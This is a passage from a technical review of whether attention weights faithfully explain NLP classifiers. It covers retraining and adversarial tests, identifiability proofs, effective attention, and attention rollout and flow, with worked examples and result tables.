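Serrano and Smith tested only text classification, and their method depends on it. In translation or language modelling, where the output can be any of thousands of words, almost any erasure might change the most probable word, so a decision flip would reveal little. Jain and Wallace also covered question answering and sentence pairs, but not text generation. Results from classification may not carry over even to question answering and inference. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train models with different attention but similar outputs, which worked for classification but failed for those two tasks.

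Both pairs of researchers also studied models in which a single attention layer feeds the output layer directly. The tests on hierarchical models erased items only from the last attention layer. Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multiple heads may behave differently, as may attention in the lower layers of a large model. Transformers such as BERT have all of these features.

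## Tests that retrain the model

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace by training new models instead of altering the attention weights of already trained ones. They found the correlation experiments convincing but disputed the evidence from shuffled and adversarial weights, although their own tests supported part of it.

Later work has questioned the correlation criterion on which the two sides agreed. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion.

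### Two objections to replacing the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace inserted attention weights that the model had not computed. In the original model, a component trained together with the encoder and the output layer computes these weights. Jain and Wallace also ran a separate search for each text, so they never showed that a single model could produce all the adversarial weights. For a 179-word review, such a search can adjust 179 weights and has to hold only one output steady, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded.

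In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) restate this objection using a philosophical theory of causal explanation. Under that theory, an experiment shows that one variable affects another only if it changes the first while holding the other causes constant. They argue that nobody can do this with attention weights, because the weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does.

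That seems too strong for the recurrent classifier. Its output depends only on the hidden states and the attention weights. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, so they isolated the effect of the weights on the output, though not the effect of a word, which influences both the hidden states and the weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". Many weightings might lead to the same output, but the model still computed a particular one. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded this, and how much it matters depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible one, it is no worse because others exist. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a faithful explanation must be exclusive. If a model can make the same prediction with very different weights, the weights do not show how it gets from the input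 to the output.

Researchers still rely on this objection. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to defend attention weights over the sentences of a court case. The objection rebuts an argument against attention but provides no evidence for it. For evidence, the paper separately removes the most heavily weighted sentences and checks whether the prediction changes.

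In slides about their work, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three requirements for faithful attention. The model should need attention to perform well, and the weights should be hard to manipulate and should remain useful in a model that ignores context.

### Uniform attention

To find out whether attention was needed, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second version of each classifier in which every word always had the same weight. They used a bidirectional LSTM and six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets. They scored each version by F1, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that it finds.

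| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention made almost no difference on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these were poor test cases, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both, including 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations, but kept SST as a borderline case.

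However, this test shows whether the task requires learned attention, not whether a particular model uses it. Tutek and Šnajder trained classifiers with learned attention and switched to uniform weights only at test time. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell by 9.8 points with Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring function and by 35.2 points with the scaled dot product. A classifier can therefore learn to depend on its attention weights even when another classifier could do nearly as well without them. An attention heatmap of a newsgroup post may still describe something the model uses.

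### Eight random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the classifier from eight random seeds to see how much variation was normal. On SST, the weights changed little. For discharge summaries without a diabetes code, they differed widely between runs, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for this class less impressive.

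Because of this variation, a hospital that retrained its model on the same records might see different words highlighted in a patient's heatmap even if the prediction stayed the same. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model, but neither would show which words in the record indicate the patient's condition.

### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model, with one set of parameters that had to produce different attention weights for every text. For each text, training minimized

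$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln\frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. The first term penalizes any departure from the original predictions. The second rewards different attention weights, especially large weights on words that the original model nearly ignored. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the weights.

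The table shows three settings for each dataset: imitation of the predictions alone ($\lambda = 0$), the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose mean Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeded 0.4, and $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | F1 | Mean divergence of weights | Mean change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
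| | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.051 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.030 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 |
| | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.038 |
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 |
| | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.022 |

Moving a share $q$ of the total weight to words that previously had none gives a divergence of $q \ln 2$. The IMDb figure of 0.405 is therefore equivalent to moving 58% of the weight, and 0.615 is equivalent to moving 89%. Even the adversary with a divergence of 0.615 classified reviews as well as the original model.

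Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the divergence for a range of $\lambda$. Most of the curves stayed low at first and rose only at large divergences. If attention were hard to manipulate, they would have risen steeply as soon as the weights began to differ. On SST, the weights could change almost without limit while the predictions changed little. The clearest exception was again the positive class of the Diabetes data, where predictions changed even at small divergences.

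These results partly support Jain and Wallace, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. Two trained models can give nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter write should make anyone seeking a single faithful interpretation hesitate. They also found that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had considerably exaggerated the effect, because it produced larger divergences in attention with smaller changes in prediction. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that the conclusion depends on the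 task and dataset.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and drew few conclusions from it. The adversary is trained to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, so it probably learns the same patterns in the data and similar attention weights. If so, the test understates how freely attention can vary. They also point out that a large divergence could mean the new heatmap is misleading or that it is a second good one.

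Another difficulty is that the adversary is a different model. Its heatmap counts against the original's only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in tests of this kind. It is doubtful, since one classifier might label a review negative because of "waste of time" and another because the reviewer wanted to leave the cinema, and both heatmaps could be faithful. Jain and Wallace's search avoids this problem because it keeps the same model.

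The adversary shows that a model can predict accurately without producing a trustworthy heatmap. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that training can even shift a model's attention away from words it still uses.

### Learned weights as a guide for another model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that transforms each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, and supplied its attention weights from outside during both training and testing. For comparison, they also trained a version that learned its own weights. The table gives F1 scores.

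| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than uniform weights or those the simpler network learned itself, although the advantage on SST was small. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the LSTM's weights capture some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. The result is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary.

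It is not evidence that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. A larger weight on "waste" gives that word more influence in the simpler network, but it may not in the LSTM, because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

A good score may not even show that the highlighted words are important. The LSTM processes the whole text before computing the attention weights, so the weights can carry information about the answer. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which attention highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the model could then predict the class from the position of the highlighted word, regardless of what the word meant.

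To show that something similar can happen in practice, Bai and colleagues added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review. Their model computed its attention from the full review but could put weight only on these tokens and the first five words. In a version that simply summed the weighted vectors, the model used the added tokens as a code for the class. Positive reviews had 68.0% of their weight on "A", while negative reviews had 0.1% there and 93.4% on the other three.

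The setup made this more likely, because the first five words of a review often contain little information about its verdict. Bai and colleagues also did not test guided networks. But if an LSTM's weights contain such a code, a network that trains with those weights could also learn to use it.

The poor performance of the adversary's weights is also less decisive than it looks. Wiegreffe and Pinter took them from adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, a stronger setting than they used for any of the best-performing adversaries. On Diabetes, this adversary classified worse than the original model, with an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775. Its training also rewarded it for putting weight on words to which the original model gave little, so its weights could be expected to perform poorly. Anemia was the one dataset where the adversary's weights did not perform poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute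 this to a skew towards positive cases and a handful of telltale words that made the useful weights hard to replace.

On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews with an F1 of 0.905, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial weights are not as good as the learned ones. However, the result also supports Jain and Wallace, because it means a classifier can be as accurate as the original while its heatmaps are less useful than uniform weights for identifying the words that matter.

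### Tying hidden states to their words

Other researchers accepted that ordinary training does not make attention faithful and tried to change the training. If the hidden states mix information from the whole text, one remedy is to make each state more specific to its word. Mohankumar and colleagues did this indirectly by penalizing similar hidden states. In Yelp reviews, their ordinary models had put 28.6% of the attention on punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens, while the penalized models put little there. Human judges preferred the penalized models' heatmaps in 72.3% of the Yelp samples and 62.2% of the SNLI samples, which is evidence of plausibility. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the penalized models also did better on a test of faithfulness, since erasing heavily weighted hidden states changed their decisions more easily.

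Tutek and Šnajder worked on the link between word and hidden state directly. They argue that a classifier has no incentive to preserve information about individual words, because training rewards only the correct class. They tried several remedies:

- **Including the embedding.** The model appends each word's embedding to its hidden state, or adds the two together in a residual connection.
- **Tying.** Training penalizes the squared distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$, with a penalty of $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$, where $\delta$ sets its strength.
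- **Masked words.** The model also learns to fill in masked words, the task on which Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. Each cell below gives the F1 score in per cent with learned weights, followed by the change in percentage points after shuffling. The figures are averages over five runs with Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring function.

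| Dataset | Ordinary training | Embedding appended | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.7, −4.7 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.9, −2.6 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.3, −28.2 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3, −13.4 | 88.3, −14.0 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 92.8, −22.2 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

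Tying and masked words made the predictions much more sensitive to the attention weights, usually with a small loss of F1. Appending the embedding had little effect except on 20 Newsgroups, and Tutek and Šnajder say that the residual connection gave similar results. Yet on most datasets the residual connection preserved at least as much information about the words as tying did. Keeping a word's own information in its hidden state is apparently not enough to make predictions much more sensitive to attention if information from its neighbours stays there too.

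Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the output layer on its own, as if it received all the attention. In an ordinary model, most words of an example sentence gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. In correctly classified AG News texts, the average probability for a single word was 0.887 in the ordinary model and 0.615 after tying. A neutral value would be 0.5. This is further evidence that mixing makes ordinary models less sensitive to shuffling.

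The sensitivity of the new models shows that their attention weights affect their predictions, which a faithful heatmap requires. It does not show that the most heavily weighted words are the most influential, and Tutek and Šnajder do not consider their methods foolproof. The benefit may also shrink in deeper networks. In preliminary experiments on IMDb, shuffling lowered a tied model's score by 43.3 points with one LSTM layer and 21.3 with three. For an ordinary model, the drop was 13.4 points with one layer and 1.4 with three. Results for the masked-word models were erratic.

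### Adding a score for each word

Instead of changing the hidden states, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a second factor to the weighted sum:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

The score $s_t$ depends only on the word, not on the text around it. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the dimensions of the result. A second version learns a number for every dimension of the embedding, and a third applies a small convolutional network.

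Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Like Serrano and Smith, they ranked words by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two. They then removed the words from the input text, whereas Serrano and Smith erased hidden states. Classification performance stayed about the same in most cases. The table compares ordinary models with models that use the simplest version of the method, averaged over datasets and encoders.

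| Ranking | Scoring function | Decisions flipped by removing the top word, before and after | Fraction of words removed before a flip, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Additive | 8.4%, 7.3% | 0.44, 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 5.4%, 4.3% | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Gradient | Additive | 8.2%, 10.2% | 0.36, 0.21 |
| Gradient | Dot product | 6.9%, 10.9% | 0.42, 0.22 |
| Product | Additive | 11.7%, 14.0% | 0.32, 0.17 |
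| Product | Dot product | 8.2%, 11.8% | 0.41, 0.21 |

The product ranking improved considerably. For discharge summaries, removing about 44 words in ranked order was enough to flip a decision, down from 220. The attention weights themselves improved much less, and removing the word with the highest weight became less likely to flip the decision.

The formula suggests why the method helped explanations that account for what the attention weight multiplies more than it helped attention heatmaps. In a classifier with one output, word position $t$ now contributes $\alpha_t s_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes both $s_t$ and $\theta \cdot h_t$, but a heatmap of $\alpha_t$ leaves them out.

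Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their product ranking flipped decisions with fewer removals than three established methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those methods to ordinary models and their own ranking to models with the added scores. The established methods also usually needed fewer removals on the models with the added scores, so some of the advantage probably comes from those models' decisions being easier to change rather than from a better ranking.

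## What mathematics says about a single attention layer

The experiments on retrained models showed that models with very different attention weights can make nearly the same prediction. For a single attention layer, algebra shows when different weights must give exactly the same output, and what an attention heatmap leaves out that other explanations of the same model include.

### Different weights with the same output

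Suppose an attention head processes three tokens with the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Two opposite sets of weights produce the same weighted sum:

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) + 0\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

$$0\,(1,0) + 0\,(0,1) + 1\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

One heatmap would highlight the first two tokens, and the other would highlight only the third. The rest of the model receives the same vector in both cases, so its prediction is the same. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but the weights (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) also produce the output (0.5, 0.5).

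The example works because the third value vector is the average of the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that overlaps of this kind are unavoidable in long texts. If each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, at most $d_v$ of the vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A text of $d_s$ tokens therefore has at least $d_s - d_v$ independent directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting the head's output. Attention weights must also sum to 1, which can remove one of these directions. Valid alternatives therefore exist whenever

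$$d_s > d_v + 1$$

except in extreme cases where one token has all the weight. The new weights stay positive as long as the change is small enough, because softmax weights all start above zero.

In BERT-base, $d_v$ is 64, so the weights are not identifiable from a head's output in any text of 66 tokens or more. The proof does not show how much the alternative weights differ from the originals. Because weights cannot be negative, a direction that lowers a weight already close to zero allows only a tiny change.

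Predictions constrain the weights even less than head outputs do. In the recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested, a single output depends on each hidden state $h_t$ only through the number $\theta \cdot h_t$. For any text of three or more words, other weights therefore give exactly the same prediction, whereas their search for adversarial weights allowed the prediction to change within a tolerance.

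### What non-uniqueness proves

If several sets of attention weights would produce the same output, nobody can work out from the output which set the model used. But as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, the model still computed one particular set. A heatmap of that set correctly describes the computation. In the example, erasing the third token's term would leave the sum unchanged if the head's weights were (0.5, 0.5, 0), but would remove the entire sum if they were (0, 0, 1).

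Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for the claim that the weights are the reason for the output. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, share Jain and Wallace's requirement that different weights should produce a different prediction. Switching to an equivalent set of weights violates this requirement because the prediction stays the same.

Learned attention weights are not necessarily arbitrary. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows mathematically that when a simple attention classifier is trained on data containing a signal, the parameters that determine its attention weights have begun to align with that signal after two gradient steps.

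The model may also be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues' proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores before the softmax are products of queries and keys, so a text's score matrix cannot have a rank above $d_k$, the length of a key vector, which was 64 in their standard model. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each review. Every alternative would have required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

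These alternatives were random, so the experiment does not show that every alternative is unreachable. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights of ordinary transformers prone to be non-unique. They also built a transformer with longer value vectors, whose weights remained identifiable up to about 380 tokens. With short keys, its accuracy was similar to the standard model's on most of ten datasets.

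### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. If $a$ is one position's row of weights and the perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ span all the changes that leave the output unchanged, then

$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

In the three-token example there is one such vector, $(1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$. Subtracting the component along this vector from either (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0, 0, 1) gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so effective attention is unique even though different weights can produce the same output. In other cases, effective attention can include negative values.

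Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention in BERT were identical in Wikipedia passages shorter than 64 tokens and correlated less as length increased. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked at [SEP], the separator token that BERT places after each segment of text, but effective attention had no such peak.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on five language-understanding tasks, using an automatic classifier to sort BERT's attention matrices by visual pattern. Vertical stripes usually mean that many positions put their weight on a separator. On a question-answering task, the share of matrices with this pattern fell from 27.9% for raw attention to 5.1% for effective attention. On short film-review sentences, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. In the final layer, the [CLS] position's effective attention to [SEP]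 and punctuation was lower than its raw attention in most tasks, while its attention to [CLS] hardly changed. Measuring the length of the weighted vectors, as GlobEnc does, leads to a similar conclusion about [SEP].

Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it is the part that contributes to the output. This is true of the sum over tokens, but effective attention does not show how much each token contributed. With the weights (0, 0, 1), the third token supplied everything, yet effective attention assigns it only a third of the weight. Erasing a token would distinguish the two weightings in the example, whereas effective attention is the same for both. Effective attention is still useful for finding weights that make no difference, such as large weights on a separator whose value vector is zero.

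Naim and Asher tried to make the result easier to read by also requiring its entries to sum to 1. Their version, efficient attention, can contain negative entries, although they claim it never does. For three tokens with the one-number value vectors 1, 0 and 0.9 and the attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.55, −0.04 and 0.49.

They also report that Wiegreffe and Pinter's original and adversarial models have almost the same efficient attention, but the distances they list range from 0.15 on AG News to 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. The efficient attention need not match exactly, because the two models have different hidden states and can make similar predictions from different weighted sums.

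### Three explanations of one solvable model

Even if the attention weights were unique, they would be only one factor in each token's contribution. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for several explanations of a model simple enough to analyse, with one layer of attention heads and no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward network. Each head uses the attention weights of the [CLS] position. The model averages the heads' outputs and classifies a text as positive if the average is above zero.

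With a single head, the output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t, \qquad c_t = w \cdot v_t$$

where $w$ holds the output layer's parameters. The number $c_t$ is the score the text would get if token $t$ had all the weight. The attention explanation for token $t$ is simply $\alpha_t$. With several heads, people usually take the average or the maximum across heads, and the two can produce quite different heatmaps.

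Lopardo and colleagues also derived the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding. Multiplying it by the embedding gives

$$G_t = \alpha_t\left[c_t + s_t\,(c_t - f)\right], \qquad s_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q$ is the query of [CLS] and $k_t$ is the token's key. The term $\alpha_t c_t$ is the token's direct contribution. The rest arises because changing a word also changes its key, and therefore its attention weight. More weight on a token moves the output towards $c_t$, so the effect depends on whether $c_t$ is above or below $f$. Jain and Wallace's gradient scores left this effect out because they held the weights fixed.

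The remaining explanation is LIME, which treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, replaces random words with an "unknown word" token and records each output. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. For long texts in which every word is different, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient is approximately

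$$L_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha'_t c'_t\right)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $c'_t$ are the corresponding values for the unknown-word token at the same position. LIME therefore measures a word against its replacement.

An invented three-word text shows how much the explanations can differ. Suppose the scores $s_t$ are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which give the weights in the table, and the unknown-word token contributes nothing. The output is 0.3. The LIME column uses the formula for long texts and is only illustrative.

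| Word | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | Score alone $c_t$ | Gradient times input $G_t$ | LIME $L_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| "brilliant" | 0.3 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| "slow" | 0.1 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

"Film" has the highest attention weight although the word contributes nothing directly, and the weights don't show that "slow" counts against a positive verdict. The gradient score for "film" is negative because weight on that word reduces the weight on the others. If we removed "film" and rescaled the remaining weights, the output would rise from 0.3 to 0.75, an effect the LIME formula does not capture.

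Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas show that attention weights omit the value vectors and the output layer, even in a model where each value vector depends on only one word, but they don't show that gradients or LIME are faithful. The two methods also give conflicting results for the word "film". The formulas for both contain $\alpha_t$ as a factor, as do the gradient scores in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. This makes them correlate with attention, but Lopardo and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper models.

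### Attention as a gate

The importance of the weights may also depend on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that attention over a single text is a gate, a component that scales each part of a signal by a factor computed from the same signal. In the recurrent classifier, the score behind a word's weight depends only on that word's hidden state and on fixed parameters, so the attention layer multiplies each $h_t$ by a function of the hidden states. The paper concludes that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning.

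The argument doesn't apply when the weights depend on something besides the encoded text, such as the question in question answering or the state of the network as it produces each word in translation. An encoder can pick out the evidence for a film review's verdict from the review alone, but it can't identify which sentence of a news article will matter without the question.

Vashishth and colleagues tested this by replacing learned weights with uniform or shuffled ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every dataset except Multi30k. Multi30k is a translation dataset, so its results are given in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The last three columns show the change in points.

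| Dataset | Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | One text | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | One text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | One text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI | Sentence pair | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN | Question and article | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
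| bAbI, one fact | Question and story | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | Translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The contrast is large, but the design of the models explains much of it. In the sentence-pair models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, and the second text influences only the weights. With uniform weights, the second text therefore has no effect on the prediction. On SNLI, accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. This shows that the models need the information in the weights, but it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words are the most important. Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and gradients were in fact lower on CNN and bAbI than on SST.

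Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With learned weights, people judged them relevant for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI examples. The model classified about 84% of the reviews correctly in the samples with shuffled weights, compared with 91% in the samples with learned weights. On bAbI, the figures were 24% and 98%. The learned weights were thus plausible to people on both tasks, but the IMDB predictions hardly depended on them.

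The gate argument is weaker than this evidence. A gate that blocked every irrelevant word would be quite informative about what the model used. The algebraic form also does not show how much the encoder has mixed information from different words.

Vashishth and colleagues make an exception for self-attention, where the weight a token receives also depends on which token is attending to it. As they shuffled the weights in more layers of BERT, performance fell substantially, even on single-text tasks. The exception does not cover Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer model, because its [CLS] query is the same for every text and the weights act as a gate. In a deeper model, the [CLS] vector contains information from the text by the second layer, so its query varies with the text.

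The kind of task also does not determine whether attention reflects causal contribution. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the effect of interventions in two fake-speech detection tasks. The same attention mechanism had a correlation of 0.62 with causal contribution in one task and −0.28 in the other, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. In the second task, removing a branch of the model that consistently received attention lowered the error.

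## Combining attention across layers: rollout and flow

In the last layer of a BERT classifier, the [CLS] token attends to vectors that already mix information from different words, so its attention weights, the obvious ones to show in a heatmap, don't measure attention to individual input words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words, called attention rollout and attention flow. GlobEnc later adopted a modified form of rollout.

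### What last-layer weights refer to

Consider a text of two words and a transformer with two layers. Averaged over the heads, the attention weights are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where row $i$ holds the weights of position $i$. In the last layer, the first position puts 0.1 of its weight on itself and 0.9 on the second position, so a heatmap of this row would highlight the second word. But the vector at the second position is no longer just the second word, because in layer 1 that position put a weight of 0.2 on the first word. The vector at the first position likewise contains some of the second word.

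Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was correct 96% of the time. In its first few layers, different positions had different attention patterns, but in the examples they show, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that all the vectors may carry similar information by that point.

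Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in recurrent encoders. Unlike those encoders, a transformer mixes words through attention, so the weights of its earlier layers record at least part of the mixing.

### Attention rollout

The residual connection also carries information from layer to layer. Abnar and Zuidema describe a layer as adding the attention-weighted vectors to the vectors it received:

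$$V_{\ell} = V_{\ell-1} + A_\ell V_{\ell-1} = (I + A_\ell)\,V_{\ell-1}$$

Here $V_\ell$ holds the vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $I + A_\ell$ sums to 2, so they divide by 2 to get proportions:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, with the first layer on the right:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

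Entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input word $j$ for position $i$ at the top. In the example,

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.485 & 0.515 \\ 0.275 & 0.725 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first word can reach the first position at the top by two paths. Staying at the first position throughout contributes 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and passing through the second position contributes 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, for a total of 0.485. Rollout therefore gives the two words nearly equal scores, whereas raw last-layer attention gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

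If each layer only averaged its input vectors in these proportions, rollout would give each word's exact share of each final vector. But a real layer also applies a value transformation, an output projection, normalization and a feed-forward network, all of which rollout leaves out.

The residual share of one half is also assumed rather than measured. It would be right if the attention heads and the residual connection contributed equally, but the heads' output may be a shorter vector than the residual it is added to. The table shows the rollout scores for the first position under three assumptions.

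| Share assumed to come from the residual connection | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| One half | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| Nine tenths | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, yet the assumed share determines which word gets the higher score.

### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same matrices as a network of pipes. Each entry of $\hat{A}_\ell$ is the capacity of a pipe between a position in one layer and a position in the layer below. An input word's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position at the top, which is the most the network can carry between the two without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

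A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. For the first position in the example, the scores are

$$\text{first word: } \min(0.55,\,0.8) + \min(0.45,\,0.1) = 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65$$

$$\text{second word: } \min(0.55,\,0.2) + \min(0.45,\,0.9) = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65$$

With more layers, paths can share a pipe, so one cannot simply add them up and needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

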